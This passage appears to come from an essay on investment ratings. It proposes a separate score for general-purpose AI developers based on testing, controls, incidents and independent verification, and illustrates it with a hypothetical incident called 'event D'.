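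A rater could use such questions to create a separate score for companies that build general-purpose models, without changing its financial rating. Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, expects the information needs of individual and institutional investors to diverge, which is a good reason to keep the two ratings separate. The new score would use a fixed scale and cover tests, controls, incidents and outside verification. After event D, a developer that restricted the model and let independent testers check the repair would score better than one that released it anyway.
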